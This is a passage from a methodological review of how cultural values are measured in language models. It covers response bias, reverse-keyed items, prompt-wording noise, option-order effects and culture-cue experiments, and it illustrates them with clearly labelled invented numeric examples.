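The study also included 24 measures of risk preference that 1,507 people had completed. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In a task, reverse keying means that the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a model that always picks B isn't scored as risk-seeking.

Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers looked less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. The correlation between that share and the average correlation among an instrument's items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would consider very good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation among items was close to zero, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52.

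Response bias alone would produce this pattern. Before calculating alpha, researchers recode the reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more of the trait, and this turns the bias upside down on those items. If nothing but bias affected the answers, two items with the same keying would correlate at some value r, and two with opposite keying at −r. With a share p of reverse-keyed items, the average over all pairs is approximately

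r × (1 − 2p)²

If a model tends to agree or disagree with items regardless of their content, its raw answers to any two items may correlate at some value r. On a long scale, the average correlation between items after reverse-scoring is then r when every item points the same way, about a quarter of r when one item in four is reversed, and about zero when half are. A high Cronbach's alpha for a model's answers to a one-directional value scale therefore does not show that the items share a latent value, because this response tendency alone could produce it.

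Meyer and colleagues repeated the test under ten prompting conditions. Some showed the model its earlier answers, and some reversed the order of the response scale for every item. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

### From personality to values and culture cues

The instruments measured personality and risk, so extending these results to values is an inference. The amount of bias also varied by topic. It averaged 0.51 on the study's index for the risk instruments and 0.30 for the personality instruments, perhaps because training data contain more material about personality tests. The bias for value surveys could fall inside or outside this range.

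The variation was also between models, whereas a cultural evaluation usually compares one model's answers under two cues. The model's bias, however large, cancels out of the difference between those answers unless the cue changes the bias.

There is some evidence that prompt language might affect a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question's content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, first with two neutral options and then with yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. When the question was "Do you disagree…?", so that "no" meant the opposite, four of the five models still said "no" more often. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave 132% more "no" answers in German and 29% fewer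 in Polish. However, Braun used different texts in each language, which may explain part of the difference, and legal classification is a very different task from answering a value survey.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers a balanced set of items about tradition on a scale from 1 to 5 under two cultural prompts.

| | Cue A | Cue B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer to forward items | 3.8 | 4.3 | +0.5 |
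| Average answer to reverse items | 2.6 | 3.1 | +0.5 |
| Estimated latent value | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Estimated bias | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |

Under cue A, the estimated latent value is 3 + (3.8 − 2.6) ÷ 2, and under cue B it is 3 + (4.3 − 3.1) ÷ 2. Both equal 3.6. Only the bias has changed, but an evaluator with a forward-only scale would report that cue B makes the model more traditional by 0.5. With a reverse-only scale, she would report that it makes the model less traditional by 0.5. In general,

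apparent shift = value shift + (1 − 2p) × change in bias

so a scale with one reversed item in four would still report a false shift of 0.25.

The estimates assume that the cue has not changed what the items mean. The same four averages would arise if the latent value had risen by 0.5 and the cue had raised the intercept of every reversed item by 1.

### A component shared by 45 questionnaires

If response bias affects a model's answers whatever the subject, its scores on unrelated questionnaires should rise and fall together. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety and morality. The set included a Schwartz value questionnaire and one built around the meaningless word "gavagai". A single component explained 47.1% of the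 variance in the questionnaire scores. In a later analysis of the same data, the first component explained only 19.2% of the variance in individual answers.

Either response bias or item content could produce such a component. To find out which, three psychology students rated a sample of 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner experience tended to correlate positively with the component, and items that would make the respondent look good tended to correlate negatively. Models that score high on the component therefore seem more likely to claim feelings and admit faults. A habit of agreeing with everything would not by itself produce this difference between items. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so other causes could account for much of it.

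A follow-up paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case for response bias. It splits the component into two axes, one for distress and socially risky claims about oneself and the other for warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. In the original data, the distress axis correlated at 0.89 with a general tendency to agree. This correlation is hard to interpret because 226 of the items that defined the axis were forward-keyed and only 14 were reverse-keyed, so a model that agreed with everything would score high.

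They then wrote a new questionnaire and obtained usable scores from 183 models. It included two pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed", and a model that agreed with both halves of a pair got a higher score for indiscriminate agreement. The two axes correlated at 0.36, but at only 0.03 after the researchers controlled for this score. Response bias therefore probably explains most of the correlation, although a four-item index measures it only crudely.

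Item content still mattered within the distress axis. In a smaller test with 41 models, the lowest-scoring quarter agreed with distress items at an average level of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a typical person. The highest-scoring quarter rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. A fixed habit of agreeing can't explain why the lowest-scoring models agreed more with the same statements when simulating a person. However, the two prompts were worded differently, so a change in that habit may have contributed.

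The component therefore appears to mix the two. If one model scores higher than another on a value questionnaire, an evaluator should check whether it also scores higher on questionnaires unrelated to values.

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) provides evidence that models differ in more than response bias. Ten models rated over 100,000 words five times each on 14 qualities, such as morality and emotional arousal. The analysis separated each model's overall tendency to give high or low ratings from its responses to particular words. These word-specific responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with a gender. Some of this variance may still reflect response style. If a model tends to use extreme numbers, its high ratings will be higher and its low ratings lower, and the analysis would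 count this as a response to particular words.

### Value questionnaires without reverse-keyed items

Many value scales have no reverse-keyed items. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes the text of the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire used in the European Social Survey. In all 21 items, a respondent's similarity to the person described counts toward the value. The World Values Survey's items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which did best in Sokolov's invariance tests, are also all scored in the same direction, so a model that favored high numbers would look more tolerant on all three.

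Opposite values on Schwartz's circle are poor substitutes for reverse-keyed items, because a person can care about both. In the German sample that GESIS reports, the correlation was only −0.20 between power and its opposite, universalism, and −0.02 between tradition and hedonism.

The usual remedy for response bias is centring, Schwartz's correction, which subtracts each respondent's overall average from each of their scores. If every answer contains the same bias b, a respondent's score for one value is w + b, where w is the latent value, and their overall average is w̄ + b, where w̄ is the average of their latent values. Subtracting the average removes b and leaves w − w̄.

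Centring also removes w̄, which may be useful information. Borg and Bardi (2016) suggest in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that people with high averages may be more guided by values in general. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, respondents' averages correlated at 0.978 to 0.995 with the first principal component of their value scores. Centring therefore discards nearly all of the largest source of variation, whether that variation reflects bias or a real difference between people.

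Centring can also make a value appear to change when it didn't. Suppose a questionnaire measures ten values with the same number of items each, and a culture cue raises five of them by 0.6. The overall average rises by 0.3, so after centring, those five values appear to rise by 0.3 and the other five appear to fall by 0.3. If hedonism is among the other five, the evaluator may report that the cue made the model less hedonistic, although no answer about hedonism changed. The evaluator can avoid this error by describing centred scores as relative priorities and reporting the overall average beside them.

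GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of groups but raw scores for factor analysis. Centred scores add up to zero, so when one rises others have to fall, which distorts the correlations that a factor model is fitted to. But an invariance test on raw answers is still affected by the response bias that centring is meant to remove.

Forced choice also removes the effect of the habit of agreeing. The evaluator shows the model two portraits, one traditional and one hedonistic, and asks which is more similar to the respondent. The model has no statement to agree with, but it may still prefer whichever portrait comes first or is labelled A. The lottery tasks that Meyer and colleagues used had this weakness, so an evaluator should present every pair in both orders. Like centring, forced choice measures only relative priorities. Published value surveys mostly use rating scales,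 so people would also need to answer in the forced-choice format before anyone could compare them with the model.

Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the response scale on half of the items, an easier option that nobody has tested. This could reveal a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not for the word "agree", because the word would move to the other end of the scale and the model could still choose it.

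The remaining option is to write reverse-keyed items, but good ones are hard to write. In the follow-up by Plisiecki and colleagues, the reversed items on the warmth axis performed worst of all item groups, with an average quality score of 0.14 compared with 0.58 for the best group. Some of them, such as one about being bad at charades, were not clear opposites of what the scale measured.

A reversed item that seems like a plausible opposite can still produce misleading scores. Suppose the forward portrait describes a woman who tries to follow her family's customs, and the reversed one describes a woman who wants to break with them. A persona who is indifferent to customs resembles neither and might answer 2 to both on a five-point scale. The formulas would give her a latent value of 3 and a bias of −1, even though she has no response bias. Evaluators should therefore try new items on people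 first. If the items are real opposites, people's forward and reverse averages should be strongly negatively correlated, as they were in the personality inventory.

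## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

Researchers test whether answers depend on how the prompt presents the question, which reverse-keyed items don't show. They keep the culture in the prompt fixed and change details that should make no difference, such as making the tone friendlier or reversing the list of options. The answers usually vary anyway, and this variation is the noise level. A shift between a Swedish and an Egyptian prompt has to be clearly larger than the noise before an evaluator can attribute it to the country.

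### Thirty versions of one instruction

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ten questions used to build the Inglehart-Welzel map. They wrote 30 versions of the system prompt by combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". In the friendly prompts, they invited the model to share its thoughts. The "combative" prompts were blunt rather than hostile, and one included an instruction to answer "directly and decisively". No prompt named a country. In a separate test, they sent one prompt ten times with different random seeds.

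Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, the largest shift, and Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues' country prompts moved GPT-4o an average of 0.85 units closer to the countries. Mistral-7B gave usable answers to the question about God under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so its large shift may partly reflect which prompts it answered.

A model's answer to a single question can also vary between prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10 under 30 prompts, and its rating differed from the first prompt's in 25 of the other 29.

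Some of this variation may reflect differences in meaning among the ten descriptions rather than an artifact of wording. For example, "a world citizen" suggests a cosmopolitan outlook that "an average person" does not, which could be why a model would answer more liberally as a world citizen.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

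Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation of the answers to the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. For GPT-4o on the happiness question, the ratio is (0.32 + 0.38) ÷ 0.59, or 1.19.

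Of the 117 pairs of model and question with enough answers, 49 had a ratio above 1, and the median was 0.87. The highest ratio was 5.56, on the abortion question for AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers. That figure is uncertain because AceGPT-7B gave usable answers to only five of the ten repeats and nine of the 30 prompts. Larger models were not always steadier, as GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

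The formula adds the two standard deviations, which overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. Variances add in that case, so the noise for GPT-4o on happiness would be √(0.32² + 0.38²), or 0.50, and the ratio would fall to 0.84. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. When the variances of their published components are added instead, the ratio falls below 1 for about a dozen of the 49 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten repeats were identical on every question, but Anthropic's interface offers no seed to vary, so the measured sampling noise of zero is probably an underestimate.

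The ratio also describes a single answer. An average over 30 prompts varies less, so a model's average position can still be meaningful when the ratio is above 1.

A bigger problem for cultural comparisons is the ratio's denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the "cultural signal" but which measures how much these twelve models disagree. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of only 0.57 despite its unstable ratings, because its own noise is 1.23 and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2.16. If the models were more similar, with a standard deviation of 1, the same answers from Claude would give a ratio of 1.23. One erratic model could also widen the spread and make all the others look more reliable.

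An evaluator who wants to compare cultures can replace σ_culture with the spread between culture cues. She asks one model the same item under each cue, using every wording each time, averages the answers for each cue, and takes the standard deviation of those averages:

σ_cue = standard deviation of the model's average answers under the different cues

The result no longer depends on other models, but it does depend on the countries used as cues. Sweden and Egypt will usually give a larger spread than Sweden and Norway, so she should also report the gap for each pair of countries she discusses.

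The numerator needs to change too. If a formal tone raises the answers under both cues by one point, the gap between the cues stays the same. Only wordings that change the gap are a problem. Suppose two models rate the importance of God under four wordings:

| Wording | Swedish cue, both models | Egyptian cue, model A | Gap, model A | Egyptian cue, model B | Gap, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
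| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |

Under each cue, both models' answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 across wordings, and σ_cue is 2.8 for both, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.46 for both models. But the gap between cues is 4 under every wording for model A, while for model B it is either 2 or 6. The evaluator should therefore calculate the gap separately for each wording and use the standard deviation of those gaps as the noise, which is 0 for model A and 2.3 for model B.

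Rewording a questionnaire can considerably change the size of a real gap between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in several languages, first with the official statements and then with paraphrases. One shift between languages in GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.78 points with the official wording and 2.59 with the paraphrases. The direction was the same, but an evaluator who used only the official wording could have reported an effect nearly twice as large as one who used only the paraphrases.

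Even a gap that is the same under every wording can come from item bias, so low noise doesn't establish a value shift.

### Refusals and replacement wordings

Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B refused the question on national pride. The map requires answers to all ten questions, so neither model has a position on it. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these three model-question pairs from their totals. Counting them as zero variation would have made a model that never answers look perfectly reliable.

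Refusals are unlikely to be random. Safety training tends to make models avoid contested subjects, which are the ones on which cultures differ. Abortion and homosexuality were also among the few World Values Survey items for which Sokolov found people's answers reasonably comparable between countries, so refusals can remove some of the best items. A model might answer the abortion question when cued to respond as a Swede but decline it when cued to respond as an Egyptian. An evaluator who averaged the remaining answers would then be comparing scores based on different sets of questions. Refusal rates for each item and cue would reveal this.

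Rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise its noise-to-signal ratio. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question had a median ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten questions, and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

They suggest that the paraphrase had masked AceGPT-7B's refusals, and that restoring the original wording exposed the problem on the abortion question, which became the least reliable. A simpler explanation is that abortion, with a median of 1.38, was already the second least reliable. Either way, a replacement wording is a new item, and an evaluator has to test it before comparing a model's answers to it with people's answers to the original.

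### Option order, labels and answer format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind cultural evaluations: that results don't depend on question format (stability), that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others (extrapolability), and that prompts can make a model represent a given culture (steerability). It used five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

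The stability test used 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of an option. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the human populations of the 15 countries. Reversing the options could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

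Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a hiring decision. They used GPT-4o to rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and had the five models judge the candidates. They varied the rating scale, the role assigned to the model, whether it rated letters singly or in pairs, and whether it had to give reasons first. The largest effect came from asking for reasons, which changed the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Changing the role also changed several preferences, but this is weaker evidence of an artifact. Khan and colleagues think a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach should judge a letter alike, but a real coach might well value different things from a manager.

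Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality in forced-choice questions. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs. It again favored some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time. This rules out a strong stated preference, but GPT-4o could still have a weak one that appears only when it has to choose, or it could have learned that neutrality is the safe reply. Evaluators should therefore report results from both formats.

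A model that favors the first option may be reacting to its position or to its label, usually the letter A. *GYROval*, the benchmark based partly on Welzel's emancipative values, reviews the evidence. On knowledge questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four options, Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favored C. Removing the letters reduced GPT-3.5's imbalance on their index from 5.5 to 1.0, so the letters probably caused most of it. On survey questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models tended to choose A even when the options were in random order. After they adjusted for order and labels, the answers came close to uniformly random, which suggests that some of these models had no stable opinion to measure.

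Reversing the list changes both the position and the letter of each option, so the evaluator has to vary them separately to distinguish their effects. In the question on respect for authority, "a good thing" could come first or last, with the letter A or C in either place. A model that follows the letter will choose the answer labelled A, one that follows position will choose the first answer, and one that responds to the content will choose the same answer in all four arrangements.

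### Extrapolation and steering

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then repeated this with every smaller combination. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the six-dimension clusters barely better than chance. The match improved as they added dimensions and eventually exceeded 0.8 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

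The human data showed the same pattern, so the result is more a warning about narrow questionnaires than a finding about language models. The models' clusters are also hard to interpret. Each model answered for a different fifth of the countries, so two countries could end up in the same cluster because the same model had portrayed both.

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the 180 opinion questions as people from the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. Software that searched for a better prompt, using half of the human answers as training data, reduced the ratio to 1.94. They conclude that the people of one country are a better guide to another country's opinions than a model prompted to represent that other country.

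This comparison may make the models look worse than they are. If each country's figures are averages over many respondents, they will lie near the middle of the scale and close to one another. A model that gives one whole-number answer per question will be further from those averages, as an ordinary individual from that country would be. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that the first prompt caused much of the failure.

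Later studies, which used different questions, both support and qualify these results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any of the five models, was still sensitive to wording in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, but its noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 on only one question of ten. When *GYROval* let five models reason before they answered, they kept the same choice 90% to 97% of the time. In the cover-letter experiment, asking for reasons had been the most disruptive change. Newer models may be more consistent when they reason, or *GYROval*'s scenarios may make them less likely to change their answers. Neither study repeats the test of steerability.

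### Stable rankings and shifting scores

*GYROval* supports a weaker kind of stability. Its September 2026 results show that models can stay in roughly the same order even when a change in conditions shifts their scores considerably. The benchmark has 224 short scenarios, one for each combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values. Each scenario offers two acceptable actions that reflect opposite values on one of two axes, obedient to emancipative or sacred to secular. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on the emancipative or secular side. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

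The table shows how well the rankings agreed when each condition changed. The measure is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

| What changed | Agreement expected by chance | Obedient–emancipative axis | Sacred–secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Topic (7) | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language (2) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature (2) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

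The models' ranking was most stable at the top and bottom. In the middle, the model T-lite moved from 19th to 4th place between roles on the emancipative axis. The scores changed more than the ranking. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging someone else's behavior. Scores differed by a similar amount between topics.

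Some of the difference in a model's scores between roles may have nothing to do with the roles, because each role has its own scenarios. A model's score for a role on each axis is based on 28 scenarios. If a model ignored the role and chose the emancipative side in about 65% of scenarios, chance differences between the sets would still produce a gap of roughly 0.19 between its highest and lowest scores. The gaps in *GYROval* range from 0.07 to 0.50, so the largest ones probably reflect the role, but confirming this would require giving a model the same scenario in different roles.

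The fixed order of the options may also explain some of the rankings' stability. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option would score high in every role, topic and language, and so keep its rank. *GYROval* mentions a pilot study that found no substantial order effect, but gives neither its sample size nor its result. The discussion also describes the method as robust to variations in how the prompt is formulated, but the benchmark used a single template and no paraphrases.

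Even a perfectly stable ranking would not show that an item keeps its meaning under a new culture cue, because ranks only compare models with one another and don't measure how each model's answers change between cues. Suppose three models rate the importance of God at 3, 5 and 7 under a Swedish cue. Under an Egyptian cue, the item's intercept rises by 2 for every model while their latent values stay the same, so the ratings become 5, 7 and 9. The order is identical and Kendall's W is 1, but the whole shift is item bias. The ranking may also change when the item keeps its meaning, if the cue causes a large value shift in one model and none in the others.

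*GYROval* treats the changes in score as grounds for rejecting measurement invariance, but that doesn't follow, because invariance doesn't require equal scores. Human answers would help settle the question, though they wouldn't be enough by themselves. Nobody has yet given these scenarios to people, so an evaluator can't tell whether people's choices also differ by a fifth of the scale between judging others and acting for them.

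### Repeats, paraphrases or more items

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide whether to repeat each prompt, write more paraphrases or add items. Generalizability analysis, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps with this choice by estimating how much of the variance in the answers comes from each source, then predicting how precise a different design would be. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, the generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between the systems under study. The chapter distinguishes this from validity, because consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing.

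For the gap between two culture cues, the calculation can be written as

variance of the average gap = V_I ÷ I + V_W ÷ W + V_IW ÷ (I × W) + V_R ÷ (I × W × R)

I, W and R are the numbers of items, wordings and repeats. V_I is how much the true gap varies from item to item, V_W is how much it varies from wording to wording, and V_IW is how much it varies between combinations of the two. V_R is the random variation between repeats. In the invented example used here, V_I is 0.30, V_W is 0.20, V_IW is 0.10 and V_R is 0.60. Each design below uses 300 answers per cue.

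| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.18 |

Differences between repeats are the largest source of variance here, yet thirty repeats of one wording give the least precise result. Even 300 repeats would leave the standard error at 0.49, because repeats reduce only the last term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, where averaging reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

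An evaluator still needs some repeats to estimate the components. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that with one answer for each combination, chance variation can't be separated from the effect of that particular combination. Nguyen and Ahmad had only one answer per prompt in their wording test, and they give conflicting accounts of the temperature they used for the commercial models. If it was above zero, σ_prompt for those models includes sampling noise as well as the effect of wording.

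A model can give the same answers on every run even when those answers are bad. In a pilot study in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model graded 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. This produced a reliability of 1.000, and would have done so however bad the grades were. *GYROval* ran most models 30 times per scenario at temperature 0, and their choices were typically the same on more than 99% of the runs. The 6,750 answers from a typical model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, so nearly all of the repeats could have been replaced by runs with reversed options or paraphrases.

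Each source's share of the variance has to be measured for each kind of task. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between items accounted for 43.4% of the variance on MMLU, the test of knowledge, and prompt wording for only 0.5%. Extra repeats added almost nothing. Using the same budget for more items, and then for more wordings once the items ran out, halved the error. Wording probably matters more for value questions, which have no correct answer to keep a model's replies consistent, but Messing didn't test any.

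*GYROval* quotes a less secure figure in favor of fewer repeats. It reports that raising the number of repeats from 1 to 20 improved the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, citing an earlier version of Żatuchin (2026), *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, a study of 12,933 answers about brands. Żatuchin has since withdrawn projections of this kind because they extrapolated beyond the three prompts that had repeats and gave no margins of error. The three prompts also asked for different things (a description of a brand, its strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation), so they were not paraphrases.

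The corrected study is more useful as a warning that a large variance share can have more than one explanation. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in how positive the scoring software rated the answers, but only 5.1% once Żatuchin left out English. English answers had received 591 of the 668 negative scores. They may have been more critical, or the software may have treated English differently. Multiple-choice value items avoid that kind of scoring, but a large share for the culture cue would be similarly ambiguous, since a value shift and item bias would both contribute to it.

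V_I deserves attention for the same reason. If the gap between the Swedish and Egyptian prompts varies widely from item to item, adding items will make the average gap more precise, but the variation may itself be item bias. If most of the items share a stereotype about Egypt, thirty of them will estimate the wrong quantity more precisely than ten.

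## Experiments that change the culture cue or the language

Changing the country or language in a prompt usually shifts a model's answers, but so does changing the prompt's tone, so the size of the shift means little by itself. It matters more whether related items shift together and whether the answers get closer to those of people in that country.

### A named country compared with a change of language

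In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared these two cues on ten models of the GPT-4o generation. They used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and all 24 from Hofstede's survey, and paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Dutch with the Netherlands. Some prompts changed only the language and told the model to answer from the perspective of a human. Others named a nationality, either in English or in the local language. Each model answered each question 12 times under each cue.

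The table gives the average variation between countries (the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean) and the average correlation with people's answers across countries. The correlations cover Hofstede's six dimensions and the 23 World Values Survey questions with enough variation.

| Culture cue | Variation, World Values Survey | Variation, Hofstede | Correlation with people, World Values Survey | Correlation with people, Hofstede |
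|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Nationality, in the local language | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Nationality, in English | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

People's answers to the World Values Survey questions had a variation of 0.21 across countries. Changing only the language therefore shifted the models' answers nearly as much as people's answers vary between countries, but mostly in different directions. An evaluator who measured only the size of the shift would have mistaken language for a good culture cue.

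Translating the prompt also made naming a nationality less effective. For example, when the models answered in Arabic with no country named, their answers correlated at 0.26 with Egyptians' answers and at 0.69 with Germans'. When the Arabic prompt named an Egyptian perspective, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.51, so the models' answers still resembled Germans' answers more. The same perspective in English gave 0.48 and 0.39. Even in English, the answers correlated best with Iranians', at 0.67, perhaps because the models were portraying a generic Middle Eastern country.

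*LLMs and Cultural Values* also tested prompts that changed only the language and specified no perspective, but left the answers out of the main analysis because the models switched between answering as a person and answering as software. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, explaining that an AI doesn't need any. Averaging those answers would produce a score that represents neither the person nor the software.

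The correlation with people's answers varied by item. With language as the only cue, it averaged 0.62 for the acceptability of casual sex and 0.55 for the importance of religion, but −0.14 for the importance of politics. The politics correlation was negative under every cue and lowest with the English nationality prompt, which worked best overall. With only 11 countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the figure for any one item is uncertain.

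Items on closely related subjects also moved by different amounts. Under the English nationality prompt, the models' variation between countries was about 70% of the human figure for prostitution and sex before marriage, but 49% for homosexuality and 40% for abortion. If one latent value drove all four items with the same relative loadings as in people, these percentages should be similar. The difference could come from item bias, or from the models' tendency to rate homosexuality as highly justifiable everywhere, because a high average lowers this measure of variation and leaves less room for scores to differ near the top of the scale.

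### When two cues for the same country disagree

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests all four kinds of culture cue on newer models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers asked each model 101 questions based on the World Values Survey for 13 country-language pairs.

Naming the country generally changed the models' answers more than changing the language alone did, though not always toward people's answers. Asking for a prediction moved three of the four models most clearly toward people's answers. Assigning the model an identity or telling it about the user had weaker or less stable effects. The answers improved mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and the material side of work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

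The 21,008 answers include one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model (101 × 13 × 4 × 4). With only one answer per combination, random variation makes comparisons on a single question unreliable, though it matters little for an average over 101 questions.

Telling a model the user's nationality need not have the same effect as assigning the model that nationality. A model can accurately describe what most Egyptians think about divorce and still give an Egyptian user the same advice as anyone else. A difference between the answers a model gives when playing an Egyptian and when predicting an Egyptian's answers is harder to justify. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* points out that both tasks require the model to estimate how someone from the country would answer. If the model predicts that an Egyptian would choose 9 but chooses 6 when playing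 an Egyptian, the two answers can't both be its best estimate.

Such a gap has several possible causes. A model may attribute an opinion to others but avoid stating it in the first person, even in a role. The gap is then a prompt artifact, because the role-play answer is a poor measure of what the model would predict. The model may also interpret the role as one particular person and the prediction as being about a typical person. The two prompts then measure different quantities, which an evaluator can check by specifying "a typical person" in both.

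Until a researcher knows why the two cues produce different answers, she can't call either answer the value that the model associates with Egypt. She can still report the difference between two countries separately for each cue. If the difference between Egypt and Sweden is 4 points under one cue and 1 point under the other, the results establish the direction of the difference but not its size.

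### How researchers detect a biased item

Even careful translation can change an item's meaning. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used the World Values Survey's official translations and noticed that some made the item on "having casual sex" more specific. Translated back into English, the German version refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal marital relationship, which would include sex between a faithful unmarried couple.

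A lower rating in Arabic could reflect the wording or a more conservative attitude. Researchers separate the two by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), or item bias. They match respondents from the two groups on the latent value, then compare their answers to the item.

In an invented example, an evaluator creates 100 Swedish and 100 Egyptian personas and sorts them into three levels of attachment to tradition, using a set of other items. Of the Swedish personas, 60 are low, 30 are in the middle and 10 are high. Of the Egyptian personas, 10 are low, 30 are in the middle and 60 are high. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Under the Swedish cue, all three items get the same answers.

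| Attachment to tradition | Swedish cue, items A, B and C | Egyptian cue, item A | Egyptian cue, item B | Egyptian cue, item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| All 100 personas | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

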